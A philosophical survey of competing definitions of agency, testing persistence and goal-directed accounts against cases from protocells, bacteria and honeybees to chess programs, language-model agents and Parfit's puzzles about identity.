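| Protocell that can't adjust its intake of food | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

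The protocell, which does nothing when food runs short, shows why a theorist might want adaptivity as well as self-made constraints.

### Self-maintenance without agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that even a system that passes all these tests may not be an agent. They distinguish four conditions, each with its own way of failing:

- **Autonomy.** The system regenerates the constraints it depends on while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings. Flames and vortices fail this.
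- **Goal-directedness.** The system tends to maintain or recover the conditions that support its survival. A machine fails if a designer sets its target, and so does anything that merely settles into equilibrium, like a marble in a bowl.
- **Agency.** An internal structure that the system itself maintains changes how it deals with its surroundings in the light of possible futures. A system with only fixed feedback fails.
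- **Open-endedness.** The system can change which variables, actions and standards matter to it. A learner that only adjusts numbers within a fixed set of options fails.

Systems don't have to meet these conditions in order, and some meet unusual combinations of them. A virus, for example, evolves and has large effects, but López-Díaz and Gershenson do not count it as autonomous because outside a host it can't regenerate what it needs to continue.

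The argument for separating agency from self-maintenance is based on timing. A system can maintain itself by restoring its condition after each disturbance, which requires a response only to what has already happened. On this view, an agent selects among possible interactions in light of what hasn't happened yet. Some photosynthetic bacteria, for instance, have an internal daily clock and start preparing for daylight before dawn. A cell that started preparing only when light struck it would be reacting, though it might survive just as well in some environments.

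This boundary is open to dispute. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, hold that "there is no life without agency". They count basic life processes as one level of agency and add further levels for more flexible behaviour, so they would call an organism an agent even while it was only digesting a meal. López-Díaz and Gershenson object to treating agency as simply coming with life, because this doesn't explain how agency could arise gradually from simpler matter. But a theorist can explain how self-maintenance arose gradually and still call it "agency", so the objection doesn't settle which usage is better.

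The anticipation requirement may also exclude too much. The bacterium that swims towards sugar compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago and acts on the trend. This could count as a very short look ahead, since the cell changes its behaviour before it runs out of food, or as a reaction to a change that has already occurred. If it is only a reaction, the bacterium is not an agent, even though it is the founding case of the biological persistence accounts.

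López-Díaz and Gershenson propose measurements to make such disputes testable. Their anticipation test has two parts. Suppose observers predict which cells in a group will survive the next day. They are wrong in 30% of cases when they know only the cells' surroundings and present reactions, and in 20% when they also know the state of each cell's internal clock, so the clock improves their predictions by 10 percentage points. Experimenters then stop the clock in some cells and give others a treatment that uses the same energy but leaves the clock running. If 40% of the cells with stopped clocks prepare for daylight, compared with 70% of the others, the clock makes a difference of 30 percentage points. A system must pass both parts, because a clock that only predicts survival might be a side effect, and one that only affects behaviour might be ordinary feedback.

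Another measure, the semantic closure index, is the share of the parts connecting signals to their effects, such as receptors, that the system makes or maintains itself, with each part weighted by its importance to the system's survival. For example, a small robot made of living cells might rely on an implanted light sensor, with a weight of 6, and on a chemical receptor that its cells produce, with a weight of 4. Its index would be 4/(6 + 4) = 0.4. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat real robots of this kind, known as xenobots, as hard cases for their theory rather than simply calling them agents.

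López-Díaz and Gershenson also name results that would count against the measures. In 2025, Katla and colleagues described artificial polymer vesicles, tiny closed compartments that grow and reproduce. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not regard these as agents, since reproducing isn't the same as acting on possible futures. The measures would be too permissive if the vesicles scored highly, and too weak if living collectives that can reorganise themselves scored no better than a fixed regulator. They describe the programme as preliminary, so its value depends largely on experiments not yet done.

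Their theory doesn't support the no-goals claim. They say agency appears when a goal-directed organisation becomes anticipatory, so on their main account every agent has goals, and its most basic goal is to remain viable.

### The chess program

Unlike a flame, a chess program pursues an end skillfully but maintains nothing, so every persistence account excludes it. Tomczyk notes that many artificial intelligence researchers call a system an agent if it operates with some independence for a purpose its designer specifies. By their definition, a chess program is an ordinary agent, and the persistence account is too narrow.

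*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* defends the exclusion by distinguishing whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its standards of success come from the system itself. The chess program evaluates its own behaviour fairly well, since it rates positions as it searches, but its programmers and the rules of chess determine what counts as winning.

Soto and Sonnenschein argue in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025) that when machines appear to express agency, it reflects the agency of the people who made them. That seems right about a chess program's standard of success, but less so about its moves, which may surprise its programmers and beat them. A critic can also apply the argument to living things. Natural selection shaped how a bacterium finds sugar, so perhaps the bacterium no more causes its own behaviour than a robot lawnmower does. The persistence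 theorist can answer that a bacterium needs sugar now, whatever its history, while a lawnmower doesn't need short grass.

If precariousness is what matters for agency, engineers may be able to turn a chess program into an agent without changing how it plays. Suppose they keep the only copy of the program in memory that needs power to keep its contents, and they cut the power as soon as the program loses a game. The program now has to win to continue existing, although it calculates its moves exactly as before. Defenders of goal-directed accounts will find it absurd that this could make the program an agent.

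A persistence theorist could accept the result, arguing that agency depends partly on having something at stake. Or she could exclude the program because it doesn't make or repair its own memory. That is consistent with what she says about the pilot light, but it makes agency depend on where a system's parts come from, even when their origin doesn't affect how the system chooses.

### Dying for the colony or the cause

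Any persistence account that counts a bacterium as an agent must also count an individual honeybee, since she spends weeks feeding, keeping warm and avoiding danger. But her sting is a difficulty for such an account, because she dies if it lodges in a bear's nose. If the only standard for her actions is whether they keep her alive, then stinging the bear counts as a failure and missing it as a success.

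The bee's sting doesn't look like a mistake. She aims it well, her body has specialised equipment for it, and other bees in the same situation do the same. This weakens the possible defence that the bee is acting against her own norm, as a person does when she eats something that makes her ill.

Treating the colony as the thing that persists is more promising. A honeybee colony replaces its workers, regulates the temperature of its nest and repairs its comb, so it plausibly maintains itself. The stinging bee then resembles a white blood cell that dies fighting an infection, which we don't consider a failure of the body. However, the sting can now be judged by two standards, since it is good for the colony and bad for the bee, and only the colony's standard matches our judgement that the sting succeeded.

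The lineage is another candidate. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball quotes James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, two critics of the idea of biological agency, as suggesting that an organism's "goals" are outcomes that enhance its inclusive fitness. This measure includes the organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely related they are. Suppose a worker's sting enables the colony to raise 20 more young that will breed, each related to her by 0.3, but reduces her expected number of offspring, each related to her by 0.5, by 0.1. The gain is 20 × 0.3 = 6 and the loss is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so selection strongly favours stinging.

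This explains why bees sting, but it does little to support a persistence account. A lineage has no membrane and repairs nothing, and leaving more descendants is different from remaining the same thing. DiFrisco and Gawne's suggestion fits better with a goal-directed account in which natural selection is the source of the goals.

A defender of the definition can say that when someone dies for a cause, that person's commitment persists. Suppose a prisoner refuses to save her life by betraying her friends. If she betrayed them, she would survive as an organism but would no longer be the loyal person she had been. But she doesn't remain a loyal person by dying either, because she is no longer a person at all. So if the definition requires her identity to continue, neither option satisfies it.

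Her refusal makes more sense if loyalty is a constraint on what she does while she exists. "Never betray your friends" requires only that she never betray them, and she can die without violating it. This is probably the best explanation a persistence theorist can give of such cases, but it explains her refusal by the constraint alone, and the constraint doesn't require her to persist.

The defender could say instead that the prisoner's cause outlives her. Often it does, but people also die for causes they know are lost. If the prisoner is the last member of a defeated movement and her friends cannot be saved, neither the movement nor her friends will persist because of what she does.

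Each of these replies has some merit, but together they make the account suspiciously easy to defend. If a theorist can say that the bee is preserved when it feeds, the colony when the bee stings, and a cause when a person dies for it, she can always find something that an action preserves, even when a man burns down his own house for no reason.

López-Díaz and Gershenson's procedure for testing self-maintenance would prevent this. Investigators must first state the phenomenon, scale, period, proposed boundary and measures of viability, then test whether the system regenerates its constraints. They must also check whether their result holds under other reasonable ways of dividing up the system.

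If we apply this rule to the bee and name the colony in advance, we can predict that bees will sting more readily near the nest than when foraging far away, and that the queen, whom the colony can't easily replace, will be able to sting without dying. Both predictions are correct, and the queen survives because her sting has much smaller barbs. The claim about the colony is therefore falsifiable. But inclusive fitness leads to the same predictions, so they don't show that self-maintenance is the better explanation.

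The same rule is harder to use with the prisoner. If we say in advance that her loyalty is what must persist, we can predict that she will refuse to talk. We can make the same prediction by saying that she wants to protect her friends, and that goal also explains why she might talk if she learned that talking would save them.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, usually with added instructions, memory and tools. People use these agents for multi-step work such as writing software, where an agent might change a program, find that a test still fails, work out why and try something else. It looks more like an agent than the thermostat does on the causal test from *Discovering Agents*, at least for a range of tasks, because it adjusts when its actions turn out to have different effects.

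Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that these systems struggle to meet any standard of agency, because we first have to be able to identify an agent and recognise it again. A human being's body and unified mind make this possible, and a corporation has stable institutions such as the law. Language-model agents have neither kind of anchor, Perrier and Bennett argue, and they inherit four problems from the models inside them:

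- The model keeps no record of earlier exchanges unless someone supplies it again.
- The same request can produce different answers.
- Small changes in wording can produce large changes in behaviour.
- Everything reaches the model as text, including the description of the agent itself, so it is hard to separate the agent from its surroundings.

In the simplest case, a model with no memory or tools answers a single request. Perrier and Bennett doubt that we can distinguish an agent here from the model, the user's words or the situation they describe. Adding the conversation history makes later answers more coherent. But a user or another program can shorten or rearrange that history, so the continuity doesn't belong to the model. Several agents may also run on one model at once.

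Perrier and Bennett propose ways to measure these problems in *Agent Identity Evals*. One test gives an agent an identification number and asks for it several steps later. Another measures how closely an agent's description of itself returns to the original after a misleading instruction is corrected. If the instruction moves the description 0.4 units from the original, on some measure of difference in meaning, and the correction reduces that distance to 0.1, the agent has recovered 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 75% of the distance. In their experiments, agents' descriptions of themselves drifted from the original over repeated interactions.

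The proposed measure of persistence from one session to the next can't distinguish a small drift from a large one, because it divides the difference between neighbouring sessions by the largest difference between any two sessions. Suppose an agent's self-description changes by 0.1 between the first and second sessions and by another 0.1 between the second and third, so that it ends up 0.2 from where it began. Its score is 0.5. If every difference were ten times smaller, the score would still be about 0.5.

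A persistence account requires the agent to maintain itself, so even a perfect score for consistent self-description would not make a language-model agent a self-maintaining system. A printed book contains the same description of itself every time it is read, and an agent's stored instructions may be consistent only because engineers keep them in a file. Conversely, a person who describes herself differently to her employer and her sister is still an agent.

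The four problems affect a goal-directed account differently. If rewording a request changes what a system pursues, we can't predict its behaviour well by attributing a goal to it. But reliability is a matter of degree, and engineers can improve it without giving the system any stake in its own survival. This part of Perrier and Bennett's case could therefore weaken as systems improve, while the persistence account's reasons for excluding them would remain.

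*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* gives one such reason, which is that language models imitate patterns in human text and depend on external signals to evaluate their outputs. An agent that runs tests on its own code does check its work in an ordinary sense, but somebody else usually decides that passing those tests is worthwhile. López-Díaz and Gershenson similarly allow that current artificial systems may be impressively skilled, but argue that they don't make success meaningful for themselves. They think an artificial system could become an agent if it regenerated its own organisation and standards, whereas Soto and Sonnenschein doubt that machines could develop even minimal agency of their own.

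Some people argue that highly capable agents will need to maintain a self whether or not their designers intend it. In a hostile and changing environment, thinking takes time and energy, so an agent has to decide what is worth thinking about. They claim it can decide well only if it suffers the consequences of its mistakes. An agent that keeps learning would also need something stable to organise what it learns, or new lessons would disrupt the old ones.

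The chess program casts doubt on the first half of this argument. It faces an opponent who tries to outwit it, and it can divide its limited time among possible moves without having anything to lose. Proponents accept that a narrow system may manage without a self and make the claim only for systems that must adapt to almost anything. They may be right, but their claim is about what a capable agent needs, not what makes something an agent. Someone who holds the standard view can agree that a language-model agent would complete long tasks more reliably if it protected its memory and instructions, and can treat this self-maintenance as a means to finishing the tasks.

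### RNA, bacteria and firms

So far the test cases have mostly caused trouble for persistence accounts, but one argument uses a list of cases to support them. The forum post *A structural account of agency, with implications for alignment* starts from the requirement that a definition must cover everything that could plausibly be an agent, from RNA and bacteria to human beings and corporations. It then eliminates the usual candidates:

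- An RNA molecule has no rewards.
- A bacterium doesn't predict in any rich sense.
- A corporation doesn't minimise surprisal.
- The simplest agents represent nothing.

The post defines agency without mentioning goals. It requires a causal loop that runs through the agent and part of its environment and depends on its own activity to continue. The two sides of the loop must share information, but neither can be fully predictable from the other. The post concludes that most current AI systems aren't agents, including a language model predicting text similar to its training data.

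The definition depends largely on which cases we count as agents. Many people would not call an RNA molecule an agent, and López-Díaz and Gershenson's reason for denying that a virus is autonomous seems to apply to RNA too. If we replace RNA with the chess program on the list, we have to drop the requirement that the loop depend on its own activity, because the chess program doesn't meet it.

The elimination is also incomplete, because showing that RNA has no rewards and represents nothing doesn't show that it has no goal in a weaker sense, such as Nagel's or the evolutionary one. According to the post, another definition with the same coverage would be a counterexample, but nobody has proposed one. Levin and Resnik (2026) might disagree. In *Mind Everywhere*, they defend an account of goal-directedness meant to describe what all active agents have in common, whether evolved, engineered or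 both, and they emphasise that such descriptions should be experimentally testable. If their account succeeds, broad coverage is not an advantage unique to definitions without goals.

The definition may also include too much. A candle flame draws in air, the moving air changes the flame, and this loop stops if the flame goes out. In a draughty room, the flame and the air carry some information about each other without being fully predictable. So the flame seems to meet the post's conditions unless we add a requirement like adaptivity.

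Firms fit a persistence account fairly well. A company recruits staff to replace those who leave and has to earn money to pay them, and it would soon collapse if it stopped doing either. Tomczyk argues that groups can meet Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency without being alive, although they depend on their living members to do so. But some firms are easier to understand through their goals. A company that several builders set up to construct one bridge may dissolve when the bridge is finished, as its founders planned, and it would be strange to call this a failure.

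### Does biological agency add anything?

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, raise a more general objection. They argue that there is no evidence that the idea of organisms as agents can advance experimental research, and that complex feedback mechanisms, which operate at several scales and evolved through natural selection, better explain the same phenomena.

They are partly worried about circularity. If our only evidence that a bacterium has the goal of finding sugar is that it ends up near sugar, we can't then use that goal to explain its movement. Ball quotes them as requiring some detectable sign of a goal besides the outcome of the behaviour, and he agrees that this is a good point. DiFrisco also told Quanta Magazine that the claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable unless they can report on their own mental states.

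Ball replies that agency is something for biologists to explain and doesn't compete with their explanations. Biologists still use the concept of photosynthesis even though they can describe each of its molecular steps. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not how a particular chase will go, which depends on how hungry the fox is, what the ground is like and whether the fox has young to look after. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how animals combine such factors and settle conflicts between their goals.

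This answers the charge that agency must be something mysterious over and above mechanism, but it doesn't yet show that the concept is useful. Biologists know how to test whether a leaf is photosynthesising, but they don't agree on how to test whether a cell is an agent. The philosopher Samir Okasha told Quanta Magazine that agency often seems to be just a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability of organisms to respond in different ways. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, find that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but risk leaving things out.

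A persistence account partly answers the circularity problem. We can discover that a cell needs sugar by withholding it and watching the membrane fail, without first observing where the cell swims, so the need could help explain the swimming. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept all of this and still ask why anyone should call it agency rather than "self-maintenance".

López-Díaz and Gershenson's experiments raise the same question of whether the word "agent" is useful. A biologist could stop a cell's internal clock and measure the consequences without using the word. It would be more useful if López-Díaz and Gershenson's measures identified a group of systems, such as slime moulds, animals and some future machines, that also shared other properties nobody had measured beforehand.

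## Who or what decides which identity must persist

A biologist can find out what a cell needs by withholding things and seeing whether the cell dies, but only if she can tell when it has died. Every persistence account similarly needs something to settle what the system is and which changes it can survive. If an observer's choice settles this, the observer also helps determine whether the system is an agent.

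### A thermostat in different frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the decision depends partly on the observer. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and adapt four conditions for it from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to what it senses in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues claim that judging whether a system meets each condition first requires a separate choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

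We could draw a thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall or include the heater. The physicist Niels Bohr gave a similar example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of her or as an object in her hand. We could also put a learning program's random number generator inside or outside the boundary. The same program makes random choices if the generator is inside, and responds predictably to random signals if it is outside.

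Whether a thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model includes. *Discovering Agents* found that a thermostat passes the paper's test for agency only if the model includes the thermostat's designers.

It is even easier to find a goal that fits a system's behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal. Its behaviour also fits a reward of zero for every outcome, because no other behaviour would earn more. We need a further principle, such as simplicity, to rule out such goals, just as we did with the rock's made-up utility function.

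A thermostat turns the heater on at 18 degrees and off at 20. The thermostat adapts several times a day if any change in output counts as adapting, but never adapts if only a change in its rule counts, because it always responds to 18 degrees the same way.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. Their argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof, and their conclusion is broader than their premises. They say that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, but about the source of action they say only that two plausible sets of variables can give different answers. A bacterium, for example, might still count as an agent in every frame a biologist would find plausible.

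They also describe the choices as arbitrary, but choices aren't necessarily arbitrary. A car's speed depends on whether we measure it from the road or from a passing train. The road is the better choice for issuing speeding fines, and once we have chosen it, the speed isn't up to us.

### What this does to a persistence account

The argument about goals weakens a persistence account the least. Someone who holds the no-goals claim doesn't have to infer a goal from behaviour, and someone who holds the derived-goals claim can look for what the system needs. The persistence theorist also has a reason to count only some responses as adaptive, because only some turn the system back from the limits of its existence.

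These answers all assume that we know what it means for the system to exist. Under the persistence account, several of the choices therefore depend on a single one, the choice of identity, which can change whether the thermostat counts as an agent.

The thermostat is usually not counted as an agent because it would still exist in a cold room. But suppose we group the thermostat, the heater and the air together as a "warm room", which exists only while it is above 15 degrees. The warm room is precarious, because in winter it would soon cease to exist if its heater stopped. It also corrects its temperature before it falls to 15 degrees. The thermostat is now part of something that maintains itself, only because we described the house differently.

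A persistence theorist can fairly reply that the warm room is a contrived object that doesn't make its own heater. But this reply means that persistence under constraints can't define agents until something else has ruled out contrived identities.

### Measuring whether a system still exists

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge a similar problem in their theory of meaningful information. The scientist, not the system, supplies the viability function, which measures the extent to which the system still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy as this measure but consider alternatives. One is the probability that the system is in a specified set of viable states, but specifying that set is extremely hard even for *E. coli*. Another is the system's distance from thermal equilibrium, but this doesn't work in general because some systems, such as a pan of liquid heated from below and cooled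 from above, have no equilibrium to measure from.

The scientist also chooses where the system ends, what starting conditions to assume and how long a period to study. For human beings, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a period between 100 milliseconds, about our fastest reaction time, and 100 years. They hope to make these choices more objective by searching for the boundary, period and starting conditions that maximize some measure of meaningful information. Such a search might also identify agents automatically.

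Their simulated food-seeker shows why this is difficult. Scrambling the agent's knowledge of where its food is lowers its viability by about 22.1 bits. Suppose we treat ten copies of the agent, each in a separate world with its own food, as one system. Entropies of independent systems add, so scrambling all their knowledge lowers the combined viability by about 221 bits. If we chose the boundary with the largest loss, we would choose the ten unconnected agents over any one of them.

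Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define a ratio that divides this quantity by the amount of information the system has about its surroundings. The ratio is about 9.5 both for one agent (22.1/2.32) and for the group of ten (221/23.2), so it gives no reason to prefer either boundary. A better measure might require the parts of a system to depend on one another. That would exclude the group of ten, but it would also build a particular view of identity into the search.

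They assume, too, that the division between system and environment stays the same throughout the period, and leave growing systems for future work.

### Death or growth

A caterpillar forms a chrysalis, much of its body breaks down, and a butterfly comes out. As a biologist and a philosopher note in The Conversation, an observer without genetic data would not know the two were connected unless she watched it happen.

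Suppose a caterpillar continues to exist only if it still crawls, chews leaves and has a caterpillar's body. Forming a chrysalis would then kill it. A persistence account would imply that the caterpillar is breaking its most basic constraint, and that a drug to prevent the change would save its life.

Now suppose the caterpillar only has to keep its process of self-maintenance unbroken. Forming a chrysalis is then a stage of growth, and the drug stunts the animal. The chemistry is the same in both descriptions, but the drug is good for the caterpillar in one and bad for it in the other.

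DiFrisco and Mossio (2020), in *Diachronic Identity in Complex Life Cycles*, give a reason to prefer the second description. They argue that an organism remains the same only if a continuous causal process links the successive ways in which it is organised, whatever happens to its materials and functions. A continuous process also links a parent to its offspring, so they add that identity ends when the number of continuous organised systems changes, as when one splits or two fuse. There is one system before metamorphosis and one after it, so the butterfly is the same organism as the caterpillar. When a bacterium divides, one system becomes two, so the original bacterium no longer exists.

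Counting is harder when the split is uneven. A strawberry plant sends out a runner, which takes root and eventually becomes a separate plant. There are now two plants, but most gardeners would say the old one is still there.

The philosopher Colin McGinn, by contrast, argues in *Becoming and Identity* that a caterpillar *becomes* a butterfly without being identical to it, because a caterpillar is a worm and a butterfly isn't. He doesn't think this is bad for the caterpillar, which has been transformed rather than destroyed. If he is right, a persistence account can't treat every loss of identity as a failure.

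### Parfit's empty questions

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that questions about identity sometimes have no answer. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) gives the example of whether England was the same nation after 1066. Nobody thinks this question must have an answer, but many people think there must always be an answer to whether they will still exist. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) describes a club that stops meeting and starts again some years later with the same name and rules and perhaps some of the old members. If we know all this, we learn nothing more about what happened by asking whether it is the same club.

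In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit extends this to persons with a series of imaginary operations. In each, surgeons replace some proportion of his cells with exact duplicates. If they replace none, the person who wakes up is Parfit. If they replace all of them, many people would say he is only a replica. It is hard to believe that a sharp line separates these cases, so that replacing a few more cells makes the difference. Even if there were such a line, nobody could find it, because everyone who woke up would believe he was Parfit.

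Parfit concludes that in the middle cases there is one course of events and more than one way to describe it. We could decide on a rule, just as we could decide that an audio system is still the same system if its new parts cost less than half its original price. But the rule would be a "mere" decision and wouldn't reveal a further fact.

For Parfit, the physical and psychological connections that make up identity come in degrees, but identity is all or nothing. So on his view, a person in the middle cases doesn't partly survive. In 1987 he denied that a future pain could be partly his.

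A persistence account has trouble if the connections between an agent's present and its future come in degrees, because a constraint needs a line between persisting and not persisting. One option is to draw the line by convention. The other is to say that an agent does better the more closely its future is connected to its present, but then the agent has a ranking of possible futures, and so a goal in the decision theorist's sense.

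The problem mostly doesn't arise for cells, because damage past a certain point spreads until the cell falls apart, so few cells stay between intact and destroyed for long. Parfit also allows that some questions about animals have answers we must discover. If something strange happened to an unknown animal, whether it had survived would depend on whether the process was part of its kind's natural development. The caterpillar may be such a case.

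A person's practical identity is more like the club. Suppose a judge takes one small bribe in thirty years and regrets it. We can say that she became a judge in name only, or that she was still a judge but had a lapse. It is hard to see what else we could discover that would show which description is true.

Parfit also argues that identity isn't what matters in survival. He imagines that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body. He would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded, so he asks how "a double success" could be a failure. He can't be identical to both of the resulting people, but each is connected to him in every way that matters.

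Requiring strict identity would make division the worst thing that can happen to a bacterium, which would be odd. A persistence theorist would do better to require continuity.

Mark Johnston objects to Parfit's principle that if one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter. He thinks the higher-level fact may matter and give the others their importance. Persistence accounts usually fit his view, since under them a reaction in a cell goes well only if it helps keep the whole cell going. Parfit's example of division doesn't refute this, but it suggests that the whole that matters may not be a single individual.

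### Is "agent" a natural kind?

Parfit didn't deny that persons exist, and in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* he withdrew his earlier claim that we could fully describe reality without mentioning them. In the 2026 forum post *Agency is not a natural kind*, SJ Beard takes a similar view of agents, inspired by Parfit's.

Beard understands a natural kind as a category that reflects how the world is rather than what we are interested in. Gold is a standard example, but weeds are not a natural kind because they are just plants that gardeners don't want. Beard expects a natural kind to have a clear boundary, or to depend on a clear property that things have to varying degrees, and thinks agency has neither. When we ask whether something is an agent, we want to know how it makes decisions and acts on them. The word "agent" summarises the answers well when people deal with one another,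 but it may mislead us about AI systems.

One commenter replied that agency is as useful to science as many other biological concepts, so Beard's standard may be too high. Beard accepted that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either. Another commenter argued that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any organism that moves, senses and manipulates things. Beard answered that evolution often produces things that are just good enough, so the goal-directedness it produces may stay imperfect.

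Others objected that Beard had mainly argued against agents that maximise a utility function, which is only one idea of an agent, and Beard conceded that this focus might be misplaced. The argument may therefore not apply to persistence accounts. Whether a cell rebuilds its membrane greatly affects the cell, regardless of what anyone is interested in, so "self-maintaining system" might be a natural kind even if "agent" isn't.

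A description can be useful without being true. Beard recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule trying to kick them. This was good safety advice, but it didn't make uranium an agent. Similarly, even if self-maintaining systems do form a natural kind, we would still need a reason to call them agents and not to call a chess program one.

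Perhaps we don't need a single answer. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) allows that different fields may need different concepts of agency, and uses one that involves deliberating with a model. But Walden (2018) argues in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* that agency is an "essentially contested kind", like art. People who disagree about whether a pile of bricks is art usually aren't just using the word in different ways. If agency is like this, goal-directed and persistence accounts are rival views of one thing, and we can't settle the disagreement by giving each its own word.

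### How far a system can draw its own boundary

Enactivists reply to Abel and colleagues that a living system draws its own boundary. An observer may group a cell with a nearby grain of sand, but removing the sand doesn't affect the cell's reactions, whereas removing the membrane soon stops them. This difference doesn't depend on the frame anyone chooses, so it is good evidence that some boundaries are more than an observer's convenience. The evidence also doesn't rely on the argument that observers would otherwise need further observers without end.

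The answer is less helpful about identity over time. Barandiaran and colleagues say they will use "individuality" and "identity" interchangeably, but being distinct from one's surroundings now is different from being the same thing later. A membrane shows which molecules belong to a bacterium today, but if the bacterium divides tomorrow, it won't show whether either of the resulting cells is the same bacterium.

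A system may also be part of a larger one that maintains itself, as a honeybee is part of her colony. The bee may die when she stings to defend the colony. If the bee and the colony each draw their own boundary, we can't tell from those boundaries which of the two must persist.

Theorists who accept the enactive starting point don't always try to explain the boundary. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats the argument about observers but sets aside how a system determines its own boundary, treating the distinction between system and environment as a precondition. It then examines how an action can begin inside the system. Cummins (2014) warns in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy* that agency in particular depends on the observer and how she frames the observation. A cell could then maintain itself independently of any observer even if its status as an agent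 depended on one.

López-Díaz and Gershenson give the system a larger role, since an open-ended system can rebuild the norms that define its own future viability. It therefore helps determine what counts as its survival, as well as where its boundary is. This raises the question of whether to judge a change by the old norms or the new ones. A radical change may count as death under the old norms, as metamorphosis would if a caterpillar had to keep chewing leaves to survive, while almost any change that produces something viable will count as a success under the new ones. Requiring an unbroken process between the old system and the new one, as DiFrisco and Mossio do, would rule out some of these changes, but theorists set that requirement, not the system.
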